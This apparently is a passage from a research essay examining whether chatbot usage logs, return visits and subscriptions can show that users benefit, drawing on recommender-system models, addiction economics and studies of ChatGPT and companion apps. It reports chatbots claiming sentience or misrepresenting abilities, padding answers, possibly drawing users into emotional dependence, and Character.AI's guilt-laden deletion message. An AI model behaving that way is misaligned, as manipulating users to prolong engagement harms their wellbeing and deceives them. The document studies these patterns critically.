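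Someone who talks to a chatbot until one o'clock every morning may value the conversation more than sleep and be acting sensibly, or may want to sleep and fail to stop every night. The theorem also allows for someone who has no preferences and follows a fixed routine, and for someone who always picks the option they want least. All four would behave exactly the same way.

The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any usage log contains. A developer could predict each user's next message perfectly and still not know whether sending it made the user better off.

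Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, an explanation is about as simple as one in which the rewards are reversed and the planner seeks the worst outcome, because reversing both takes only a few extra instructions. They also argue that a realistic account of human biases would take a longer program than the absurd accounts, but this claim is less secure because they support it with informal arguments and the result depends on the programming language.

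Some of these explanations are implausible, such as the one in which chatbot users are trying to make themselves miserable. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgments often match. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. With a few such assumptions, an observer may be able to learn the rest from data. The theorem therefore allows for strong evidence about user benefit, but anyone who infers benefit from usage is relying on an assumption that didn't come from the usage data.

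Assumptions that look harmless can determine what an analyst concludes from behavioral data. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) examines whether an analyst can detect present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, from when people finish tasks that have a deadline. Someone who waits until the last day may be procrastinating, or may sensibly be hoping for a less busy day. The paper proves that even if the analyst knows the exact probability of finishing on each day, the data are compatible with any degree of present bias, including none, unless the analyst restricts the possible costs and benefits of the task.

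In one simulated case, a person had no present bias, meaning a parameter of 1. Analysts who made different standard assumptions about the shape of the unseen costs would have estimated the parameter at 0.56 to 0.82. All of these estimates indicate considerable bias, and some of the mistaken models fitted the data almost perfectly.

These tasks are unlike conversations with a chatbot, and Heidhues and Strack caution that their proof covers only this setting. They also show that the range of possible answers would shrink if the analyst knew, for enough days, how much the person would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that choices alone can narrow present bias to a limited set of possibilities if the analyst first makes stronger assumptions that restrict how people's circumstances affect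 the value they get from each choice.

### Whether people have two selves

One can reasonably doubt that people have separate impulsive and reflective selves that take turns controlling their behavior. Kleinberg and colleagues present this division as a simplification and say they don't rely on the psychological theories usually associated with the terms "system 1" and "system 2".

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) divides economic theories of the same conflict into three groups, which explain it by preferences that change over time, by dual selves, or by temptation as a property of the options themselves. The paper's own model has a single chooser. Each option has some enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and some temptation, and the user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two.

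This model can also give very different items the same score. If a user weights enrichment and temptation equally, a documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 ties with a gossip video with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. The user would choose either over the same alternatives, so a record of those choices can't show which one did the user more good.

Long sessions can be worse for users even if temptation plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the version with the longest sessions is not the best one for users, it must either be more moreish than the best version or have a longer span and a lower value. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. In their formulas, with p = 0 and W = 1, content with a span of 0.5 and a value of 6 gives sessions of 2 items and a benefit of 10, while content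 with a span of 0.8 and a value of 2 gives sessions of 5 items and a benefit of 5. A chatbot that spreads a simple answer over five replies would have much the same effect on a user with perfect self-control.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) reaches a similar result with users who always choose what is best for them. In its model, a platform recommends two items each round, and the user takes the better one or neither. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone, while niche items appeal strongly to a small minority. If the minority is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by recommending only popular items. An alternative policy starts with one item of each kind and drops the niche items if the user doesn't seem to like them.

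For a platform that gives the next round 99% of the weight of the current one, the alternative lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' utility by 53.4%. Engagement hardly changes when members of the minority discover what they love, because it counts whether a user took something and not how much the user liked it. A large enough experiment would detect the small difference in engagement, but a developer who relied on that result would choose the policy that is worse for users.

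The particular match between User A and User B therefore depends on an impulsive side, but the gap between engagement and benefit does not.

### Whether a chatbot session is like a feed

On a feed, the next item appears almost automatically, but a chatbot user usually has to think of something to say and type it. This difference matters for the formulas because it gives the user a chance to reflect after every reply on whether to continue.

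Kleinberg and colleagues consider a similar case, in which the user must choose the next video from a set of suggestions. Having to choose interrupts the impulse to keep watching, but the previews can trigger it again. If each preview has an independent 20% chance of doing so, one suggestion triggers the impulse 20% of the time and three suggestions trigger it 49% of the time. Chatbots that end their replies with tempting offers or show a row of suggested questions may work similarly. A chatbot that only answers and waits should have a lower p than a feed, but nobody can infer the value of p from session length.

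The model also treats items as independent draws from the same pool, but replies in a conversation depend on what came before, and their value can arrive all at once. A programmer may get no value from nineteen failed attempts to fix a bug, then fix it on the twentieth. Another may give up after twenty failed attempts. These sessions are equally long, and neither programmer stayed on impulse. The model cannot represent this ambiguity, which is probably very common in practical work with chatbots.

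Some kinds of messages seem to prolong conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the records of people who had frequent, long conversations with chatbots, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, adjusting for how far along the conversation already was. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient.

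The link between romantic messages and longer conversations is a correlation in an unusual group of users. Such messages may prolong a conversation, or people who are already absorbed in one may be more likely to write them and to stay. Even if the messages do keep people talking, the length of the conversation doesn't show whether they were glad of the company.

The formulas are therefore a poor way to estimate how much anyone gains from a real chatbot, and no company's data includes anything like the benefits of 49 and 1. But the argument from observational equivalence doesn't need the full model. It requires only that more than one thing can prolong a session, that these things differ in what they do for the user, and that the log records the time but not the cause. All three conditions hold for chatbots at least as clearly as for feeds, since a long conversation can come from deep interest,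 habit, loneliness, a padded answer or a bug the user is struggling to fix.

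## Whether return visits are better evidence than long sessions

The best argument for OpenAI's reading of its usage data is that returning to a chatbot after a long gap looks deliberate, while a long session can happen on impulse. Someone who meant to ask one question may still be typing an hour later. If they return the following week, though, they have had several days to decide whether the last conversation was worth having.

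The model by Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports this argument. Its users stay away when they expect to end up worse off, so a return visit shows that the expected benefit is at least zero. But it doesn't show how large the benefit is, because User B, who gains 1, comes back as readily as User A, who gains 49.

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) tries to use the timing of return visits to tell how much people come back on impulse and how much because earlier visits were worthwhile. It assumes that an impulse to return fades quickly, while the effect of a worthwhile visit lasts. The researchers worked at Meta and developed the method for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see.

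### A model of return visits

Agarwal and colleagues describe visits with a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this case the events are visits, and each visit encourages later ones in two ways, one brief and one lasting. The expected number of visits per unit of time at time t, called the intensity, is:

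λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s))]

The sum runs over the times (s) of all the user's earlier visits. The other symbols are:

- μ is the base rate, the visits that would happen whatever came before.
- α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of further visits that an earlier visit triggers through the fast part and the slow part. They can differ from one visit to the next.
- β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the two parts fade, with β₁ larger than β₂.

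For illustration, let the unit of time be a day and take the decay rates from the paper's simulations, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If a visit triggers an average of 0.25 further visits through each part, it raises the intensity by these amounts:

| Time since the visit | Fast part | Slow part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 6 hours | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 1 day | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2 days | Almost 0 | 0.03 |

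The fast part is larger than the slow part only for the first 11 hours. With these figures, it accounts for about three-quarters of the visits triggered within six hours. If real users were similar, the training label that Li and colleagues used at Meta, a new session within six hours, would mostly measure impulsive visits.

The values of α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw. One list of numbers describes the content of a session, and two other lists describe how strongly the user's fast and slow parts respond to each kind of content. A platform with the list for the slow part could recommend content that brings the user back for lasting reasons. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as the content that benefits the user.

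Counting return visits would not be enough. Over a long period, the average number of visits per day is μ/(1 − α₁ − α₂), because each visit triggers others, which trigger others in turn. If μ is 0.3, a user with an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1 averages 0.6 visits a day, and so does a user with those two values reversed. The slow part, α₂, is four times as strong for the second user, but only the spacing of the visits shows this. Agarwal and colleagues caution that a platform could raise its daily active users by making sessions so moreish that impulse keeps bringing people back.

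### What the method can recover

The paper's main theorem is that the fast and slow parts are identified. If the two rates differ, the sum of a fast-fading exponential and a slow-fading one can be split into those two parts in only one way. Once an analyst knows the rates, working out how the user responds to each kind of content is much like linear regression. The paper also proves that maximum likelihood, a standard estimation method, converges on the true values as the data grow. This is an advance on session length, from which an analyst could not tell which of User A's two probabilities was the span and which was the moreishness, however much data they had.

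The theorem applies only if the analyst already has a good numerical description of the content and the content varies enough to reveal the user's response to every feature. What the user sees in a session also must not depend on when earlier visits happened. That last condition is hard to meet with a chatbot, because users often ask follow-up questions about answers from an earlier visit.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on simulated visits by a single user, with 1,000 items and ten content features. The method's errors shrank as the data grew. They were very large when the two parts faded at the same rate and fell sharply as the rates moved apart. Recommending items by the estimated slow part gave the simulated user the most benefit possible. Recommending by both parts together, a stand-in for engagement, gave little more than half as much, even when the two parts conflicted only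 slightly.

The tests that varied the decay rates used about a million sessions. A person who opened a chatbot ten times a day would take 280 years to reach that many, so a developer would have to pool the records of similar users, as the paper suggests. The simulated visits were also generated from the formula, so the tests show that the method can recover the numbers used to generate such data, but they can't show that people behave this way. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the model on real users.

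### Why the slow part counts as benefit

The mathematics separates a part that fades quickly from a part that fades slowly. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow part is the benefit, because people may get bored with a product that offers only momentary gratification. But if a compulsion lasted for weeks and the satisfaction of a useful answer wore off by evening, the same formula would fit the same visits, and the slow part would be the compulsion.

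Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behavior, in which a person's visits may have little to do with how good the earlier ones were, so an analyst who used their method would count a lasting habit as a benefit. They still expect return visits to be a better guide to benefit than session-level engagement across a whole population, and they cite studies that found a positive correlation between benefit and long-term retention. That expectation is reasonable for most products, but the lawsuits against OpenAI concern people for whom the correlation may fail.

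Some chatbot users describe such habits. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 334 Reddit entries in which people recounted addictive use, and sorts the cases into escapist roleplay, attachment to an artificial companion, and "epistemic rabbit holes". People who post in such forums are far from a random sample of chatbot users, so the study shows that these habits exist but not how common they are.

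Dependence and usefulness can also occur together. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, found that those who called themselves dependent on chatbots reported using them several times a day. Feelings of dependence were also associated with using chatbots to make life easier and to improve one's abilities. A developer would see these users return often, and the users might agree with both OpenAI and its critics about why.

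The method can also miss benefits. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to appeal a rejected insurance claim, wins, and never needs it again. The visit was worth thousands of dollars, but its α₂ is zero because it triggered no later visits. Someone who has a letter translated every month also benefits, but returns because letters arrive. Those visits belong to the base rate, which the formula counts as neither impulse nor benefit.

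A developer that adopted the method in good faith and kept the versions with the strongest slow part would still be optimizing for engagement. If return visits are a better measure of benefit, a well-meaning developer has more reason to select for them.

### Habits that help and habits that harm

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) propose that using a product builds up a stock, which they call consumption capital, that fades over time. A person is potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. This happens only if past use raises the value of an additional unit of present use by more than it raises the future harm from continuing.

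This definition covers jogging and religion as well as cigarettes and gambling. A habit is beneficial if a larger stock makes the person better off and harmful if it makes them worse off. Both kinds can bring people back, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart. For example, two people might start using a chatbot to help with their writing in the evenings. One gradually loses the ability to write unaided, while the other learns from the chatbot's edits.

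| | Evening without the chatbot | Evening with it | Gain from using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either person at first | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| The first person a year later | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| The second person a year later | 12 | 16 | 4 |

Both people now gain 4 from each visit, twice as much as at first, so returning is equally sensible for both. But the first person is worse off than if they had never started, because even an evening with the chatbot is now worth less to them than an evening without it used to be.

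In Becker and Murphy's theory, people foresee the harm a habit will do them and start only if the pleasure is worth it to them. Under the theory, though, someone who cares very little about the future can "rationally" start a habit that will do them great harm.

The theory also predicts that few people will settle on light use of a strongly addictive product. Most will either quit or use it heavily, as with cigarettes and cocaine. Finding this pattern in a chatbot's usage data would not show that the chatbot is addictive, because a work tool that is essential in some jobs and useless in others would produce the same pattern.

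### Planning ahead without self-control

The argument for return visits assumes that they are deliberate. But people can plan ahead and still do more of something than they want to. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, studied this in smokers during the period after US states had enacted cigarette tax increases but before the increases took effect. If smokers never thought ahead, an announcement alone would not change how much they smoked. They found that consumption fell after the announcement, using monthly data that included birth records, which note whether and how much the mother smokes.

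This result fits the theory of rational addiction, but Gruber and Köszegi show that it also fits a second theory. In that theory, people consider future prices but also have present bias, so they plan to quit next month and then put it off again. The two theories predict such similar responses to prices that Gruber and Köszegi could not distinguish them with their data.

The theories disagree about whether smokers harm themselves by their own standards. If smoking is a rational addiction, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm to other people. If smokers lack self-control, it should also cover the harm they do to their future selves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at about $30 a pack, or 100 times the estimated harm to others. In simulations, even modest self-control problems raised the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

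Cigarettes are far more harmful than chatbots, and the dollar figures don't apply to chatbots, but the same reasoning does. Evidence that smokers thought ahead was not enough to show that they were choosing what was best for them, and a return visit is weaker evidence than that.

### An experiment with bonuses and limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) separated habit from lack of self-control, but they needed an experiment to do it. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded screen time on their Android phones. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

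One randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. If use is habit-forming, a temporary cut should make people use the apps less even after the payments stop. A second random draw decided who could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. People with perfect self-control would not need such limits.

| Treatment and period | Change in daily use compared with the control group |
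|---|---|
| Bonus, while it was paid | −56 minutes |
| Bonus, first three weeks afterward | −19 minutes |
| Bonus, next three weeks | −12 minutes |
| Limits, average over 12 weeks | −22 minutes |

After the payments ended, the reduction in use was about a third as large as it had been while they lasted. From this, Allcott and colleagues estimated that an extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds about a third of a minute to daily use in the next. The evidence for a lack of self-control came from people's use of the limits. Nobody had to set them, but 78% of the people who had the option were still using limits tight enough to affect their use in the final weeks.

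Allcott and colleagues combined the two results by first using the bonus to estimate that use falls by an hour a day for every $2.68 charged per hour. The limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. A charge of $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect, so the researchers used that figure as their estimate of the strength of temptation. Removing the temptation permanently would also weaken the habit, roughly doubling the reduction in use. They concluded that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of daily use, or 31%.

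That last step depends on a model in which the effect of the limits should have grown as habits weakened, but the effect shrank slightly. The participants were also not representative of American adults, and social media in 2020 is an imperfect guide to chatbots now.

The researchers could not have made these estimates from screen-time records alone. The control group's use was fairly steady, as one would expect whether the habit was strong, weak or absent. The records became informative once the researchers changed the price of using the apps and people's ability to limit their own use. A chatbot developer could run the same experiment.

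The gap between participants' forecasts and their behavior also weakens the idea that returning is a considered decision. They correctly predicted that cutting back during the bonus period would lead them to use the apps less afterward. But when they learned three weeks in advance that the bonus was coming, they hardly cut back early to prepare for it. Their response was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

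Even this experiment could not establish the full effect on welfare, because Allcott and colleagues could not estimate whether accumulated past use in itself makes people better or worse off. That is the difference between the two writers in the example above. Overuse also does not mean that a product is harmful on balance. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, notes that people can use something more than they would like and still get substantial value from it, and that a habit can reflect learning or investment that benefits the user.

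### Other reasons to come back

People may return to a chatbot because the developer prompted them to, as well as out of habit or because they benefit from it. Suppose a chatbot app sends a notification two days after each conversation, offering to continue it. Some people will tap the notification. Their visits come too late to look like impulse, so an analyst using the Hawkes model would probably attribute them to the slow part and count them as benefit.

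A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations gives people another reason to stay. Someone who has spent months explaining their job, health and family to one chatbot would have to start again with another. This stored memory is useful and closely resembles Becker and Murphy's consumption capital, but it can also keep people with a product that is now worse than a rival. If the rival would be worth $2 a week more and switching would take $100 worth of effort, the benefit would take almost a year to make up for the effort. Many people would reasonably stay to avoid that effort, so their return visits wouldn't show that they have the better chatbot.

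Other people have less choice. An employee may open a chatbot every morning because the company requires it, and any benefit may go to the employer. A student may use one because everyone else in the class does. Allcott and colleagues describe a similar situation on social media, where people who would prefer that a platform did not exist stay on it because they would miss out if they left. There is less of this pressure with a chatbot that people use alone, but competition at work or school could create some.

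### The users who remain

A developer that surveys its current users, or studies their return visits, leaves out those who have already left. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows how large the resulting distortion can be. In its model, new users arrive each period, and each existing user's chance of leaving depends on how well the system serves them and on personal circumstances the developer can't see.

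One of Ma's user types is well served and inclined to stay, with a 1 in 16 chance of leaving in each period. Another is badly served and inclined to leave, with a 9 in 16 chance. If 100 of each type arrive in every period, the numbers eventually settle at 1,600 of the first type and about 178 of the second, a ratio of nine to one. If the first type would rate the product 9 out of 10 and the second would rate it 3, the average rating would be 6 among newcomers and 8.4 among current users. Current users' ratings would therefore make the product look much better than it is for a typical person who tries it.

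Retention avoids this error because it is a share of everyone who started, but a short test of retention can still mislead. In one of Ma's simulations, a change makes the system much better for the people it serves badly and slightly worse for those it serves well. By Ma's formulas, the share of users who leave in a period falls from 14.1% to 13.6% during the test, so the developer would keep the change. The number of users rises at first, then declines and settles about 3.5% below where it began, because the small loss among the larger, more loyal group takes longer to build up.

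The users who stay aren't always the most satisfied. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulated users with different vulnerabilities under a recommender that maximized engagement. Users for whom most content was addictive mostly settled into overuse, while those for whom most of it was not addictive gradually left. Because the simulation assumed that users could become addicted, it shows that a product's most loyal users could be the ones it harms most, but not how often this happens.

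### Whether payment is better evidence

OpenAI also argues that people will keep paying for ChatGPT if it helps them. Payment has an advantage over a free visit as evidence, because someone who spends $20 a month on a chatbot gives up other things that $20 could buy, and usually makes that choice outside a conversation, when they don't feel the impulse to send one more message. If they understand the product and can cancel easily, their payment is fairly good evidence that they expect at least $20 worth of benefit from the next month.

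But that is evidence about the next month, not the whole history of use. Both writers in the earlier example now gain 4 from an evening with the chatbot, so each would pay up to 4 for it, compared with only 2 at the start. The writer who has lost the ability to work unaided would pay more because of that loss, since the price a person will pay depends on how badly off they would be without the product now.

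People with self-control problems may also pay both for a product and for help using less of it. Gruber and Köszegi note that smokers buy cigarettes and also look for devices to help them quit. In the phone experiment, participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the time limits for three weeks, although they could have used the apps less for free. A chatbot subscriber might likewise pay $20 a month for access and be glad to pay another $5 for a lock that closed the app at midnight, but the developer's revenue records would show only the $20.

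The way a chatbot charges also matters. The bonus in the phone experiment put a price on each hour, and people gave up 39% of their use for $2.50 an hour, which suggests that they valued much of that time at less than $2.50 an hour. A flat subscription can't reveal such low-value use because each extra hour costs nothing once the month is paid for. It also tends to renew automatically, so some people keep paying because they forgot to cancel. Ma suggests that monthly billing can delay the effects of a change at a company like Netflix, and a chatbot subscriber who loses interest on the third day of a billing month may likewise stay subscribed until the end of it. A renewal is more informative if the subscriber has to actively choose it, and more informative still if they pay for it themselves rather than through an employer.

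## What more detailed usage logs add

Session lengths and return rates are crude summaries of the much more detailed records that chatbot developers have. Their logs include what people typed, what the chatbot answered, when each message was sent, and whether someone closed an account or left after a reminder to take a break. One could therefore object that usage data seem uninformative only because the analyst has ignored most of them.

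This objection is partly right. In one of the earlier examples, the average session length couldn't show whether content was better or just harder to stop consuming, but the full distribution of session lengths could. Each additional kind of record can rule out some explanations, so it matters which explanations remain.

### Two misreadings in web search

Search engines had detailed logs long before chatbots did, and the obvious reading of those logs was sometimes backwards. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because the first search had failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant next to the bad results. Two of Bing's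 top business goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug would have looked like an improvement to a manager who saw only those figures.

Kohavi and colleagues concluded that Bing should try to increase sessions per user, because satisfied people come back. They wanted queries per session to fall, but only if people were still completing their tasks, since people who give up also make fewer queries. Similarly, a chatbot user who sends few messages in a session may have finished their task or given up.

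Search researchers generally counted a search with no click as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that a person who searches for the weather can read it on the results page and leave satisfied. They sampled Google searches that had no click or further search in the next 24 hours, and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. Such a page could have answered up to 55% of the sampled searches made on phones in the United States, and up to 19% of those made on computers in Japan, the lowest of the six groups they studied.

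The researchers could make these judgments because they had the words of each search. For example, someone searching for an exchange rate doesn't need to click a result, unlike someone searching for free ringtones. Even the words can mislead, though. One of the three searched for "iupui" while watching a basketball game. They would have classified this as an attempt to reach a university's website, but he only wanted to know the university's name, which he found on the results page.

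### What the text of conversations adds

A chatbot's log contains far more text than a search log and often makes the user's purpose clear. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete chat logs of 2,000 users of Zo, an entertainment chatbot that Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019. They identified seven main motivations for using it and 18 narrower ones. Some users were trolls from the forum 4chan who wanted to make Zo say offensive things. A troll who spends three hours looking for a weakness adds as much to the usage figures as someone who spends three hours chatting for company, but a reader of the two conversations can tell them apart.

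Repeated questions are harder to interpret. Someone might ask a chatbot about the same mole six times in a week. The first answers may have been unclear, the mole may have changed, or the person may be anxious and want reassurance that wears off within a day. In the "epistemic rabbit holes" that Shen and colleagues describe, people ask one open-ended question after another and try to convince themselves that they are being productive. Each question might look like one from any curious person. The habit is harmful because of what the person neglects in the meantime, which the chatbot's log doesn't include.

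The text of a conversation is sometimes good evidence that the user benefited. If a programmer writes "that fixed it, thanks", the chatbot probably helped. But the message gives almost no evidence about why the chatbot's developer chose that model.

### Timing and sudden changes

Someone who uses a chatbot from one to three o'clock every morning may be losing sleep over it, or may be a nurse on the night shift or the parent of a newborn. A log that covers several months helps, because the nurse will have been active at that hour throughout, while another user's last message of the day may have moved from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. But that change could have happened because the chatbot is hard to put down or because the user lost their job. In *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a University of British Columbia press release about her study, Shen advises people to pause if chatbots start replacing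 sleep, relationships or daily routines. Users can apply this test to themselves because they know what they would otherwise have been doing.

The pattern of use over time can provide information that total use does not. McAlister (2026), in *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*, compared 112 users of a support app called Mental. People whose sessions were longer and clustered on certain days averaged 3.5 on a 0-to-24 depression scale, while those with short sessions spread evenly over time averaged 10.6. The gap remained after adjusting for total time in the app.

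People who feel worse may check in more regularly, so these findings don't show that short, regular sessions are bad for people. McAlister measured symptoms only once and calls the findings preliminary. Users of Mental also choose a session length of about 8, 15 or 30 minutes before they start, so their long sessions are probably more deliberate than those with most chatbots.

When use jumps as a developer changes its model, the timing narrows the possible causes but doesn't identify what people were responding to. Suppose that daily messages per user rise by 8% in the week of a launch. People may be writing more because the new model is more useful, because it makes them want to keep chatting, or because it is worse and they have to ask twice, as Bing's users did. The launch may also have brought news coverage, and a school term may have started that week.

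### Longer sessions and fewer users

Session length and the number of people who want to use a product can be more informative together than either is alone. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if sessions are long but fewer people want to use the product at all, it may be very moreish and of little benefit to its users. People with good alternatives stay away because they expect to lose too much time, while those who still come stay longer.

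The paper illustrates this with users whose time is worth different amounts, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 per item. The span is fixed at 0.5, so people want two items on average, and the value of an item rises from 1 toward 1.7 as moreishness increases. The formulas then give these results, where people who stay away count as having a benefit of zero:

| Moreishness (p) | Share of people who visit | Average session length | Total items per 100 people | Average benefit per person |
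|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 2.3 | 233 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 2.7 | 245 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 62% | 3.5 | 218 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 22% | 5.0 | 110 | 0.06 |

A developer who tracked only session length would see steady improvement down the table. One who tracked total use across everyone would stop at a moreishness of about 0.4, where the benefit is near its maximum. In this example, counting the people who stay away removes most of the error.

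But the same pattern can appear when some people leave and everyone else behaves as before. Suppose a chatbot has 100 light users with 5-minute sessions and 100 heavy users with 25-minute sessions, and everyone has one session a day. The average session is 15 minutes. If half of the light users switch to a rival for quick questions, the average rises to about 18 minutes, even though the chatbot is no more engaging than before. An analyst can check for this by following the same people over time.

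Padded answers could also produce long sessions and falling user numbers, because they lengthen the sessions of people who stay and drive some others away. This combination is therefore better evidence that the product has become worse for its users than that it has become harder to stop using.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest looking at what people do after a break. If many leave as soon as a reminder appears, impulse was probably keeping them there. OpenAI could presumably check this in its logs, using ChatGPT's break reminders. But some of those who leave will already have finished, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about what a feature does to users.

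### OpenAI's study of emotional use

The most detailed published analysis of this kind for ChatGPT is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional content. To protect privacy, they had a language model read the conversations and answer set questions, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. Five of the 25 classifiers built this way covered broad themes such as loneliness and dependence, and the other 20 covered specific behavior by the user or the chatbot.

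The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. The power users' conversations triggered every classifier more often. But among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier, while a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

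This is an advantage of detailed logs, since an average over all ChatGPT users would have hidden these people. The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses. Power users were slightly more likely than users in the random sample to consider ChatGPT a friend, and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. People who considered it a friend also had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real.

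It is much less clear why heavy use and emotional use go together. The chatbot may draw people into emotional conversations that make them use it more. Lonely people may also seek out such conversations with any chatbot, or a bereavement may leave someone both lonelier and with more free time. Phang and colleagues followed power users over time and found that most changed little, while a small group's conversations became more emotional. They write that they lacked the information to tell whether the model or events in those users' lives caused this change.

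One comparison by Phang and colleagues shows how easily a correlation can mislead. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations, voice conversations triggered most classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations did. A randomized trial run alongside the study found no clear sign that talking aloud makes people more emotional, and the researchers concluded that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

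ChatGPT lets users write standing instructions about how it should respond, and the logs showed about the same rates of emotional content with and without such instructions. This does weaken one innocent explanation, that the heavy emotional use came mainly from people who had set ChatGPT up as a companion. But users can still ask for affection during a conversation, and Phang and colleagues say it can be hard to tell whether a model pushes someone toward emotional use or enables what the person already wants.

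The data are from late 2024 and involve much older models, but cause would be just as hard to establish with new ones. Even proof that a model had pushed users toward emotional conversations would not show whether its developer had selected for engagement.

### Failed attempts to quit

A failed attempt to quit is probably the strongest of these signals that people are using a chatbot more than they want to. A log might show that someone deleted their account on Sunday and opened a new one on Wednesday. But some people do this to clear their history, and others cancel after an exam and come back for the next one. The log also has no record of failed attempts by people who decide every morning to stay away but give in by lunchtime without touching their account settings.

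People's own accounts supply some of this detail. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities, counts repeated failures to quit as one of six signs of behavioral addiction to AI companions. Of the 334 Reddit entries that Shen and colleagues analyzed, 197 described symptoms. Of these, 109 described preoccupation with the chatbot, 63 conflict with work or other parts of life, and 45 relapse. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still could not stop. Of the 28 entries that rated cutting down or quitting as a strategy, 13 described it as helpful and 15 did not.

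Researchers disagree about whether to call this addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that the label requires convincing evidence of harm, distress, and impaired control and functioning, which research on chatbots had not provided. They note that at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction" were modeled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and warn against treating intensive or habitual use as a disorder. Shen and colleagues offer their cases as a response to this criticism. There is no official diagnosis yet. According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases recognizes gambling and gaming disorders, while the American psychiatric manual recognizes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming as a condition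 for further study.

The Reddit study partly answers the critics. Its cases came from searches for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and people adopt such labels easily. In an experiment with 824 adults, reported by the Greek newspaper To Vima, many people called themselves addicted to Instagram after researchers suggested that frequent use might be addictive, even if they had no real symptoms. But someone who describes repeatedly reinstalling an app, or neglecting schoolwork for it, is reporting behavior as well as a label. The study is good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and suffer as a result, though it can't show whether a clinician would diagnose a disorder.

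The critics' argument is strongest against inferring addiction from usage data alone. Their criteria for addiction concern control, distress and functioning, and a person can use a chatbot for five hours a day without meeting any of them.

Shen and colleagues also report that when users tried to delete their accounts on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, a message warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared". The most plausible reason for that wording is to discourage people from leaving. The message is better evidence that the company wanted to retain users than any number of relapses, because relapses can happen whatever the company wants. But the company could have written this account-deletion message without ever using retention to choose a model.

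### Agents that work in the background

Minutes and visits are even harder to interpret when a chatbot acts as an agent, carrying out tasks such as sending email or making purchases while its user is away.

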